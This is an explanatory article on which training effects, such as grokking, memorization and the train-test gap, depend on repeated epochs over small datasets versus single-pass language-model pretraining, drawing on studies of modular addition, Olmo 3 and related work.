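# Many-epoch training on small datasets and single-pass pretraining: which training effects depend on repetition

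## Two ways of using training data

In many-epoch training, a neural network trains on the same fixed set of examples repeatedly, sometimes tens of thousands of times. In single-pass training, also called online or one-epoch training, the network uses each example for only one update. Many findings about how networks learn come from small models trained for many epochs on a few thousand examples, whereas large language models learn mostly from text that they process once or a few times. Whether a finding from the small models also applies to large language models depends partly on whether it requires repetition.

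### Basic terms

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input and returns a probability for each possible answer. For example, it might take the beginning of a sentence and return a probability for each possible next word. An algorithm sets the parameters using the *training set*, a collection of inputs paired with right answers. The *test set* contains other examples of the same kind that are not used in training.

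The *loss* measures how wrong the network's predictions are. For the networks discussed here, it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. The loss is near 0 for a confident correct answer and ln 113, about 4.7, when the network assigns equal probability to 113 possible answers. The *training loss* is the average over the training set. The *population loss* is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution, which researchers estimate on the test set. The *train-test gap* is the difference between performance on the training examples and performance on unseen ones.

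Training proceeds by gradient steps. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient g, the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. It then moves the parameters θ a small distance the other way:

θ ← θ − ηg

where η is the learning rate. Optimizers in practical use, such as Adam, rescale g separately for each parameter but otherwise follow this scheme. An *epoch*, or pass, is one complete run through the training set. If the batch is the whole training set, an epoch and a gradient step are the same thing.

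*Weight decay* also shrinks all weights slightly at each step. In AdamW, a common variant of Adam, it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the strength. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a weight loses 0.1% of its size per step, so a weight that the gradient doesn't restore falls to about 37% of its original size after 1,000 steps. A weight stays large only if the gradient keeps restoring it because doing so lowers the loss, so weight decay favours solutions with small weights.

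A network *interpolates* its training set when it fits every training example, so its training error is zero. The loss can keep falling after that, because the probability the network assigns to each correct answer can still move closer to one.

### The two regimes in numbers

Modular addition is a standard laboratory task for many-epoch training. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each gradient step used all the training pairs, so the 40,000 steps of training were 40,000 epochs. A training set that gains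 no new examples during training is a *closed dataset*. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but got the test pairs right only after about 10,000 epochs, a delay that researchers call grokking.

Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI with versions of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, is a well-documented case of the other regime. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *Olmo 3* and released the data. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and almost every token is a target that the model has to predict from the tokens before it. The developers collected 9.31 trillion tokens and composed a training mix of 5.93 trillion from them. They trained the 7-billion version on one pass through this mix in batches of about 4 million tokens, which took roughly 1.5 million gradient steps.

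The two cases can be compared by the number of unique training targets (U), the number of epochs (R), the total number of targets processed (D = RU) and the number of parameters (N). In the addition study, each pair is one target, so U is about 3,830. R is 40,000, which makes D about 153 million. The layer sizes that Nanda and colleagues give imply that N is about 226,000.

For Olmo 3, D and N are public but R varies from source to source. Dividing the tokens in the mix by the tokens in the pool gives the average number of passes:

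| Source | Pool (billion tokens) | Mix (billion tokens) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 |
| Papers with LaTeX source | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.68 |

Some web pages occur more than once in the training mix, even though the figure for web pages is 0.55. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages by topic, scored them for quality, left out low-scoring pages and included up to seven copies of the best ones. In their example curve, the bottom 40% of pages is left out and the top 5% is included seven times. Their "one epoch" of training is one pass through a mix that already contains these copies. R, as used here, counts how many times a given text occurs in training, so it can be 7 for the best pages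 within that single epoch.

These figures give only a range for U in Olmo 3. U is at most about 5.5 trillion, which is its value if the three sources averaging more than one pass were included in full and the other sources contain no repeats. If every text appeared seven times, U would be about 0.85 trillion. The average R is therefore between 1.1 and 7, and probably well below 7, since only the best web pages reach seven copies.

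| | Modular addition | Olmo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| U, unique targets | about 3,830 | 0.85 to 5.5 trillion |
| R, passes | 40,000 | 1.1 to 7 on average |
| D, targets processed | about 153 million | 5.93 trillion |
| N, parameters | about 226,000 | 7 billion |
| Gradient steps | 40,000 | about 1.5 million |
| U/N | 0.017 | 120 to 790 |
| D/N | about 680 | about 850 |

The U/N row matters for interpolation. The answers to all 3,830 training sums would fit into about 3.3 kilobytes, and the addition network has 226,000 parameters, so it can store every answer and still have room for a general method of adding. The Olmo model's weights occupy 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, whereas its deduplicated web text takes up 36,500 gigabytes. Even with a good deal of compression and selection, a model of this size cannot store its training set word for word. It can still store particular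 passages, most likely the ones that recur.

### How far "each text once" holds

Early language models were trained with many passes over their data. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, give 100 passes for OpenAI's GPT (2018), 40 for Google's BERT (2018), and 20 for GPT-2 (2019). The figures for GPT and BERT match a table in Komatsuzaki (2019), *One Epoch Is All You Need*, but that table lists GPT-2 as "Not reported (20 or 100)", so the 20 is better read as an estimate.

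Komatsuzaki thought this reuse was wasteful when new text is easy to collect, and compared two identical models of 45 million parameters. One trained for ten epochs on 45 million tokens, and the other trained for one epoch on 450 million. The ten-epoch model took 65,000 steps to reach its best loss, which the single-pass model reached in 20,000. Common practice also moved toward single-pass training. In 2024, Charton and Kempe wrote that recent models are trained on most of their pretraining examples once, and on a few specialized collections two or three times.

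That description already seems to slightly understate the repetition in Olmo 3's training, which made 4.5 passes over mathematical pages and up to seven over selected web text. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) call repetition across epochs widespread and attribute this to computing power growing faster than the supply of good text.

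The shortage is worse for developers who use only openly licensed text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of such text and set the proportions so that no source would exceed about six passes. They trained a second model on 2 trillion tokens by going through the same mixture roughly twice, which took some sources to 16 passes. They consider that excessive, but the addition study used 2,500 times as many passes.

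Training data also contains unplanned repetition, because text is copied across the web. Ettinger and colleagues recently measured this repetition while preparing the data for Olmo 3. After the first quality filters, they had 38.7 billion web documents, of which 67% were surplus exact copies. Removing these left 12.8 billion, so each document had appeared three times on average. They then removed near-identical documents, such as the same article under a different page header, which made up 23% of the remainder. Finally, they removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which made up 14% of the remaining text. After these steps, 9.7 billion documents remained.

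These removal rates don't measure how many copies remained, but some must have. The search for near-identical documents ran separately on 32 portions of the data, so it never compared documents in different portions. The search for repeated passages ran separately on 57 portions and kept at least one copy of a passage in each portion where it appeared, so dozens of copies of a widely quoted paragraph may remain. The mathematical pages come from the same web crawl as the general ones, so a page can enter twice unless a further check catches it. Kandpal and colleagues counted two documents as duplicates only if they shared more than 90% of their 20-grams (runs of twenty consecutive words), so a document that takes four fifths of its text from another would not count as a duplicate.

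Charton and Kempe regard such partial copies as a weakness of earlier studies of repetition in language models, because the researchers did not fully control how often a given sentence appeared. They instead generated arithmetic problems, whose repetitions they could count exactly. R also leaves out paraphrases, because it counts only recurrences of the same text. Thousands of pages may state the date of the same battle in different words. "Single-pass" is thus an approximation for a real corpus, good for most of the text but poor for famous passages, licences and boilerplate.

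### Two meanings of "overtrained"

"Overtrained" can mean that a network has seen the same examples too many times, which depends on R. In recent work on language models, it more often means that the network was trained on a large number of tokens per parameter, D/N, whether or not any tokens were repeated. The benchmark is 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 to be roughly the best use of a given amount of computation. Developers now go far beyond this ratio. For example, Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

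"Catastrophic overtraining" belongs to this second usage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an earlier model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions.

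The saved versions also differed in their learning rate when they were saved, which might have explained the result. Springer and colleagues therefore trained much smaller models from scratch, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, and again found that longer pretraining could make a model worse after fine-tuning. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive as pretraining goes on, so that a change of fixed size, even random noise, does more damage. They did not see the effect in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. They varied the token budget, and their explanation does not involve repetition.

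The comparison table shows that the two meanings have little to do with each other. The addition network and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model have similar D/N values, about 680 and 850, but their R values differ by a factor of more than 5,000. "Heavy repetition", meaning hundreds of passes or more over the same examples, is a safer term for what distinguishes the addition study.

The best-known formula for predicting a language model's loss, the Chinchilla law of Hoffmann and colleagues, has no place for this difference. It reads

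L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. As Lovelace and colleagues point out, the law takes every token to be unique, which amounts to setting D equal to U. Once text recurs, a repeated token may be worth less than a new one, and formulas that allow for this need U and R separately. (Lovelace and colleagues write R_D for the passes *after* the first, so their R_D is R − 1.)

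Researchers have observed several effects when training networks on small closed datasets: generalization long after the network has fitted the training examples, a characteristic geometry that forms once the training error is zero, memorization of individual examples, and overfitting from which a network sometimes recovers. The question for each is whether it needs heavy repetition. Finding an effect in the addition network but not in a language model wouldn't answer this, because the two differ in more than R. Sums, unlike text, have exact answers. The addition network also has about 59 parameters for every training example, and Nanda and colleagues trained it with a weight decay of 1, ten times what Lovelace and colleagues describe as the standard setting for language models. Any of these differences could produce or suppress an effect even if the number of passes stayed the same.

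## What reusing examples does to the gradient

Training aims for a low population loss, but no algorithm can compute that loss or its gradient, because doing so would take every example the distribution could produce. Each step instead estimates the gradient from a batch of examples. The estimate is unbiased the first time the examples are used, but biased on later passes because the weights already depend on them.

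### Fresh and reused gradients

Let ℓ(θ, z) be the loss of a network with weights θ on an example z, and L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, z)] the population loss, where E stands for the expected value. If z is a new draw, independent of θ, then

E[∇ℓ(θ, z)] = ∇L(θ)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The gradient on one example may point well away from the population gradient, but its errors average to zero, which makes it an unbiased estimate. In single-pass training this holds at every step, since the current weights depend only on earlier examples.

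On the second pass, the gradient on an example z is no longer an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, because the first pass moved the weights θ to reduce the loss on z, so θ and z are no longer independent. The *Generalization* chapter of Dive into Deep Learning makes the same point about errors. For a fixed model, the error on a test sample is an ordinary estimate of a mean, but the training error is biased because the model depends on the training sample.

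This is also why single-pass training needs no separate test set to track progress. The loss on each new batch, computed before the update, is a loss on unseen examples. The training curve is also a test curve, so no train-test gap can develop, however long the run is.

### Estimating a mean from 50 examples or 5,000

Estimating the mean μ of a 100-dimensional Gaussian is a problem small enough to solve by hand, and it shows the downside of reusing examples. Each example z is μ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. The model is a vector w of 100 weights with loss ½‖w − z‖², so the gradient on an example is w − z and the population gradient is w − μ.

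With a learning rate of 1/t at step t, w is the plain average of the examples processed so far. The average of n independent examples has an expected squared error of 100/n, because each of the 100 coordinates contributes 1/n. One run below draws a new example at every step, and the other cycles through the same 50.

| Gradient steps | Squared error, fresh examples | Squared error, 50 examples reused |
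|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 2 |

The runs are equally good after 50 steps, when neither has repeated an example. After that, the second run keeps averaging in the same 50 examples. At the average of those examples, their gradients sum to zero, but the population gradient still has a length of about 1.4. Further passes over the same examples therefore can't remove the remaining error.

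Training repeatedly on the same 50 examples also creates a train-test gap. Their average has an expected loss of 49 on those examples and 51 on new ones, whereas μ has an expected loss of 50 on both. The fresh run also has a small gap, with an expected loss of 49.99 on the 5,000 examples it has already used and 50.01 on new ones. Single-pass training has no gap only when the training loss is measured on each batch before the model trains on it.

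In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) trained language models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, then used the final weights to score the training batches in their original order. The models did best on batches from one stretch of training, usually in the later part. On early batches, they did about as well as on text they had not trained on.

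Weight decay explains much of this pattern. AdamW steadily shrinks the weights, so an update's contribution fades over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. Other weights also change during that time, so an old update may no longer lower the loss on its own batch. The gap shrank as Bergsma and colleagues raised the number of tokens per parameter. Whatever its size, the gap cannot bias the gradient in a single-pass run, because the run never returns to those batches.

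### How much damage a second pass can do

Extra passes were useless in the Gaussian example but did no harm. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that they can be ruinous. Their setting is convex losses, which have no separate valleys for training to get stuck in. One pass over n examples with a learning rate proportional to 1/√n brings the population loss to within about 1/√n of its minimum, and no method can guarantee a better rate. From the end of the second pass, the worst-case excess is instead of the order

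1/(ηT) + η√T

where T is the total number of steps. After two passes T is 2n, so with η = 1/√n the second term is √2, whatever the size of the dataset. For a million examples, and leaving out constants, the excess loss can go from 0.001 after one pass to about 1 after two.

After a full pass, the weights can encode the whole training set, and later steps can lead to a solution that fits this set but fails on other data. This is impossible during the first pass, because the weights cannot depend on examples that the algorithm has not yet drawn.

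The proof uses more parameters than examples and a loss function with kinks, built for the purpose. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether smooth losses behave the same way. Under their formula, repetition can also be harmless if the steps are much smaller. With n passes and η = n^(−3/2), both terms come to 1/√n, which is as good as a single pass. They also found that the backward-looking gap can have the opposite sign, with the loss after one pass far higher on the used examples than on new ones.

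### A twin trained on fresh data

Worst-case theory doesn't settle what happens to neural networks on natural data, where later passes usually help for a while. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, measured the cost of reuse by comparing each network with a twin. The twin has the same architecture, batch size and learning-rate schedule and takes the same number of steps, but every one of its batches consists of new examples. The test error of the network then splits into two parts:

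test error = test error of the twin + (test error − test error of the twin)

The part in brackets is the *bootstrap error*. The split is true by definition, so it is only useful if the bootstrap error is small. The usual alternative splits test error into training error plus the train-test gap. That doesn't help explain the test error of a network that interpolates, because its training error is zero and the gap is the whole test error.

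Finding enough data for the twin is difficult. If a network trains for 100 epochs on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, its twin needs 5 million different images. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 to make 6 million similar pictures, called CIFAR-5m, and labelled them with a classifier that is 98.5% accurate. They trained one network on 50,000 of these images for 100 epochs and its twin on 5 million of them for one epoch. Both runs have a D of 5 million and take about 39,000 steps with batches of 128, and they differ only in U and R.

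The comparison uses the *soft error*, which is one minus the probability that the network assigns to the right class. At the end of training, the network that reused data and the one that didn't had very similar soft errors on test images, even when the network that reused data had a large train-test gap. This held for convolutional networks, plain fully connected networks and a vision transformer. Across 500 randomly sampled convolutional architectures with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, the two soft errors were often within 3% of each other.

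If a network trained on reused data performs like its twin trained on fresh data, then a network that generalizes well from reused data is one that learns quickly from fresh data. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network with 6.6 million parameters and a fully connected one with 1.17 billion, which can represent every function the convolutional network can. Both fitted 50,000 training images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did much better on test images. Their twins showed nearly the same difference, because the convolutional network learned faster from fresh data. The standard explanation, that gradient descent picks a better solution among the many that interpolate the training set, doesn't apply to the twins because they didn't interpolate anything. At least in this case, the convolutional network's advantage does not depend on repetition.

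### What the comparison leaves out

Nakkiran and colleagues stopped every comparison when the network that reused data reached 1% training error. They needed a cutoff because by then that network has almost stopped changing, while one trained on fresh data can keep improving. But this cutoff excludes the phase of training that most studies of small closed datasets examine. Grokking and the geometry that forms at zero training error both occur in that phase, so a small bootstrap error is no evidence for or against either.

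The repetition was also less exact than "100 epochs" suggests. In the main experiments, the training code randomly flipped each image and shifted it by up to four pixels in each direction. This gives 162 possible versions of each image, and 100 epochs include about 75 of them on average, all showing the same object. Nakkiran and colleagues found larger gaps without these changes, and also with fewer training images.

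Even before the stopping point, the twins agreed on only some measures, and their test losses diverged drastically. Continued training on reused images makes the weights grow and pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, even on test images, so the network becomes very confident in its wrong answers. This barely affects the soft error, which cannot exceed 1 for any image, but the cross-entropy has no upper limit. The agreement in soft error may therefore not carry over to language models, which researchers usually judge by their loss.

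The bootstrap error can also be large in simple problems. In a linear regression with 1,000 input dimensions and 20 examples, the twin did far better than the model that reused the 20 examples. As in the Gaussian example, the limit is how much information the examples contain, not how fast the model learns from them.

Later theory helps explain why twins start out close and then separate. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) analyzes networks without nonlinearities. When such a network trains on a fixed dataset, a "response" term links its current errors to those at earlier steps, and the gap between training and test loss builds up through this term. The term is absent with fresh batches, where noise is uncorrelated across steps and only adds variance.

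Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, extended this kind of analysis to repeated passes in mini-batches. Their model is again simple, with a trainable layer on top of fixed random features. Correlations arise between successive uses of the same batch and accumulate from epoch to epoch. When training uses little compute, these correlations have little effect and the loss follows the single-pass formula. Yang and colleagues call this regime "effectively online". Overfitting can matter once the model size that would be best for single-pass training becomes comparable to the number of examples.

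Yang and colleagues also trained transformers on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. The loss on held-out text reached its minimum after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Averaging the outputs of several independently trained models reduced the rise. Averaging would not help in the Gaussian example, where every model arrives at the same average of the same 50 examples. In these language models, some of the damage from reuse evidently differs between training runs.

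### Gradient noise with reused and fresh data

A batch gradient is noisy because a batch is only a sample of the data. The variance of this noise is inversely proportional to the batch size. Researchers had long observed that small batches often lead to better final networks, and many attributed this to an *implicit bias* of the noise, which steers training towards certain solutions even though nothing in the loss favours them. These solutions are often *flat*, meaning that the loss rises only slightly when the weights change a little.

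In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested whether this benefit exists without repetition. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-5m, another on ImageNet, and the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text. They trained each model with several batch sizes, both on a reused subset and on fresh data. The reused subset was 50,000 images for CIFAR-5m and roughly 100 million tokens for the text model. They compared the runs after equal numbers of gradient steps, to separate the effect of noise from the extra computation a larger batch requires.

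With reused data, large batches had a lower test loss at first, but small batches eventually overtook them. With fresh data, large batches stayed ahead throughout. The curves for reused data followed those for fresh data for most of training before levelling off, which extends the Deep Bootstrap pattern to text. The point at which they levelled off depended on the batch size, so how much reuse hurts test loss depends partly on how noisy the gradients are.

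Noise could hurt a fresh-data run by sending it towards a different and worse solution, or it could merely make the run wander around the path that noiseless gradient descent would take, which Vyas and colleagues call the "golden path". To tell the two apart, they trained GPT-2 with batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 steps and then switched to batches of 512. The loss fell sharply and then followed the same curve as a run that had used batches of 512 from the start, shifted in time.

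The predictions matched as well. Shortly after the switch, the model's predictions were compared with those of a large-batch model at the same loss. They differed no more than the predictions of two large-batch models with different random starting weights. This is good evidence that the noisy run had not settled on a different kind of solution.

The Gaussian example behaves the same way. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 and an endless supply of fresh examples, the expected squared error settles at about 5.3 for batches of one and 0.53 for batches of ten. If a run switches from batches of one to batches of ten, the error falls to about 0.6 within 20 steps. Vyas and colleagues prove the general version for quadratic losses: the noisy weights on average equal the weights from noiseless descent, and the noise only adds to the expected loss. But a quadratic loss has only one valley, so the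 theorem cannot show that noise never selects between solutions in a deep network, and the evidence for that claim is experimental.

A plausible explanation for the contrast is that noiseless descent takes a different path in each case. With fresh data, it follows the population loss, and departing from that path tends to make the model worse. With reused data, it follows the training loss, which can have many minima that perform very differently on new examples, so departing from the path may improve the model.

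A batch of 512 uses eight times as much data per step as a batch of 64, and large batches did worse when Vyas and colleagues plotted their CIFAR-5m results against the number of examples, so these results don't mean that developers should always use large batches. A little weight decay lowered the test loss in their single-pass runs on CIFAR-5m, so some regularization can help even with fresh data. Their "fresh" condition for ImageNet was an approximation that used ten epochs of randomly altered images.

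Researchers still disagree about whether gradient noise matters in single-pass training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) contrasts the golden-path hypothesis, under which it does not, with work in which noise draws training towards simpler subnetworks. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) found an effect of noise that does not depend on repetition. Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and the setting β₂ controls how far back the average of the squares reaches. Their analysis predicts that a higher β₂ leads to flatter solutions when batches are small and to sharper ones when batches are large.

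The first test of the prediction used a small transformer trained on a fixed set of Wikipedia text until it overfitted. A higher β₂ mostly improved the best result on held-out text with small batches and worsened it with large batches. A later test used a 280-million-parameter language model trained on about 25 billion tokens without repeating a batch, and the trend in sharpness again reversed between small and large batches.

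This is compatible with the golden path, because Vyas and colleagues compared losses and predictions, not sharpness. Two networks can make identical predictions and still differ in sharpness, for instance when one has larger weights in one layer and correspondingly smaller weights in the next. The difference could matter after pretraining, since Springer and colleagues traced the damage from fine-tuning to weights that had become more sensitive to change. Cattaneo and Shigida suggest such a link but did not test it by fine-tuning their single-pass models.

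## Delayed generalization on small closed datasets

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported their discovery that a network can fit its training examples long before it answers unseen ones correctly, and they named this delay "grokking". They trained small transformers to fill in tables of binary operations, such as division modulo 97, using part of each table for training and the rest for testing. Each element entered the network as an abstract symbol, so the network could learn what "5" means only from the equations that contain it.

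In their best-known run, the training set was half of the division table (4,656 equations). Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 gradient steps. Test accuracy stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million steps to catch up with training accuracy. At their usual batch size of 512, this means about 110 epochs to fit the training set and 110,000 to generalize. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell, so for a long time the run looked like ordinary overfitting.

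The delay depended strongly on the size of the training set. When Power and colleagues trained networks on about 25% to 30% of the table for composing permutations of five objects, each percentage point removed from the training set increased the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40% to 50%. At that rate, reaching that accuracy with 25% of the table takes five to eight times as long as with 30%. The time to fit the training set hardly changed. With larger training sets, the training and test curves stayed closer together, so the longest delays occurred when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize.

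### What changes inside the network

Accuracy curves don't show what happens during the delay. Nanda and colleagues studied it in their network that adds modulo 113 by identifying the algorithm the finished network uses, then tracing how that algorithm developed through training.

The finished network treats addition as rotation. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Its first layer stores the sine and cosine of this angle. Later layers combine the values for a and b with the identity

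cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. The last layer then gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit, that is roughly proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The candidate with the highest logit gets the highest probability. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113, which is a whole number of turns.

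One frequency isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from wrong ones. For 100 + 50 modulo 113, the right answer is 37. At k = 14, the wrong answer 45 has a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1, but at k = 35 its cosine is −0.99. Adding the cosines for several frequencies therefore leaves only the right answer with a high total. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed in most detail used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

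A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing the directions that carry the five frequencies from the network's last hidden layer raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 of uniform guessing. Removing every other frequency from the logits instead reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the network's output was evidently a small amount of noise.

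This gave them two ways to look inside the network at earlier stages. The *restricted loss* is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the terms for the five key frequencies. It is low once the network contains a working version of the rotation algorithm, whatever else it computes. The *excluded loss* is the training loss after removing only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can answer the training sums without the algorithm, which means from memory. Together they divide training into three phases:

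| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays low | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | levels off | keeps falling | falls suddenly |

During circuit formation (a circuit is a part of a network that carries out one computation), the network gradually switches from stored answers to the rotation algorithm on the training sums. The training and test losses barely change in this phase. Answers to unseen sums remain wrong because the output of the memorizing part still interferes with the algorithm's output. The sum of the squared weights falls, which suggests that weight decay drives the switch. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes most of the remaining stored answers,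 and test accuracy rises near epoch 10,000.

The sudden jump in accuracy is therefore the end of a gradual process that began more than 8,000 epochs earlier. In five runs with different random starting weights, memorization always ended around epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would occur. Their two measures depend on the key frequencies of the finished network, so they could be computed only after training.

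### Why the delay needs a closed dataset

A network training on a closed dataset sees every example again each epoch, so it can reach a low training loss by memorizing the answers. Memorizing an answer doesn't lower the loss in single-pass training, where examples don't repeat.

The cost of storing answers grows with their number, whereas a general rule costs the same for a thousand examples as for a million. Nanda and colleagues suggested that this difference explains grokking. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned the idea into a theory with testable predictions. They describe training as the minimization of

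cross-entropy + ½λ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. Even when every training answer is correct, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy, but they usually take larger weights, which the second term penalizes. Training comes to rest where these two forces balance.

Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. If a network's memorizing circuit and a more efficient generalizing circuit both fit the training set, shifting weight to the generalizing circuit lowers the sum of the training loss and the weight-decay penalty, even though training accuracy is already perfect. If the network also learns the generalizing circuit more slowly, it will memorize first and generalize later.

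They checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, a generalizing table that was correct on all inputs and another that was correct only on the training inputs. Gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each table contributed to the output. Test loss fell late, as in grokking, when the generalizing table was more efficient but slower to learn. There was no delay when both tables were learned at the same speed, and test loss never fell when the generalizing table was less efficient.

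The theory implies a *critical dataset size* above which storing the examples takes more weight norm than the rule does, so weight decay switches from favouring memorization to favouring the rule. To test this, Varma and colleagues measured the efficiency of each circuit separately on addition modulo 113. They used networks trained on random answers, which can only memorize, and networks trained on large parts of the addition table, which use almost only the rotation algorithm. For a given logit, the memorizing networks' weight norm grew with the number of examples they stored, while the generalizing networks' norm stayed the same at every dataset size. The random starting weights caused a lot of variation, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

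The theory also predicts that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained a network on the full addition table, so that it generalized perfectly, and then continued training it on a small subset. If the subset was below the critical size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, an effect they call *ungrokking*. The network went back to memorizing even though the subset contained no new or contradictory examples. Accuracy dropped sharply at nearly the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. This also fits the theory, in which weight decay affects how fast the network changes but not which circuit is more efficient.

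Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs with training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums. At least six ended with *semi-grokking*, a late rise to partial test accuracy, which was 83% in the example they show. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking, since it is consistent with the theory but doesn't strictly follow from it.

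In experiments that varied the amount of training data, delayed generalization appeared only at some dataset sizes. On addition modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues saw grokking when they trained on 30% to 50% of the addition table. With 60% or more, the network generalized at once, and with 10% or 20% it had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. For addition modulo 401, networks trained on 5% or 10% of the table never generalized, and those trained on 20% or 30% did so immediately, so none of these training sets produced a delay. Generalization is therefore favoured above the critical dataset size, but a noticeable delay may occur only in a narrow range above it.

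One of their results seems to contradict the claim that the critical size doesn't depend on weight decay. On addition modulo 53, with only about 840 sums in the training set, networks with a weight decay of 1 did not generalize, but networks with a weight decay of 5 did. The lower weight decay may have only delayed generalization until after training ended. When a run stops after a fixed number of epochs, there is no way to tell whether the network would have generalized much later or never.

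### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay cannot be the full explanation, because the million-step run of Power and colleagues used none. Nanda and colleagues found that their own network didn't grok without some form of regularization. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights didn't. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does, which would also explain why grokking is slower when weight decay is weak.

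Another explanation attributes delayed generalization to large initial weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) compared networks with different weight norms. Plotted against the norm, training loss is usually L-shaped and test loss U-shaped, so networks can fit the training set at any sufficiently large norm but generalize well only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights fits the training set quickly and generalizes only after its weights have shrunk into this range. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic datasets.

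Shrinking weights can't be the general cause either. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports grokking in networks trained without weight decay whose weight norm rose during training, including on a modular arithmetic task. The paper's explanation is that the network first fits the training set without changing its internal features and learns useful features only later.

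In this first stage, which researchers call *lazy* training, the weights w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the output f is nearly linear in them:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) acts as a fixed set of features, determined by the random starting weights. Training only changes how much each feature contributes to the output. Such a model can fit a small training set, but it generalizes badly if the task requires features that the starting weights don't provide. In *rich* training, the features themselves change.

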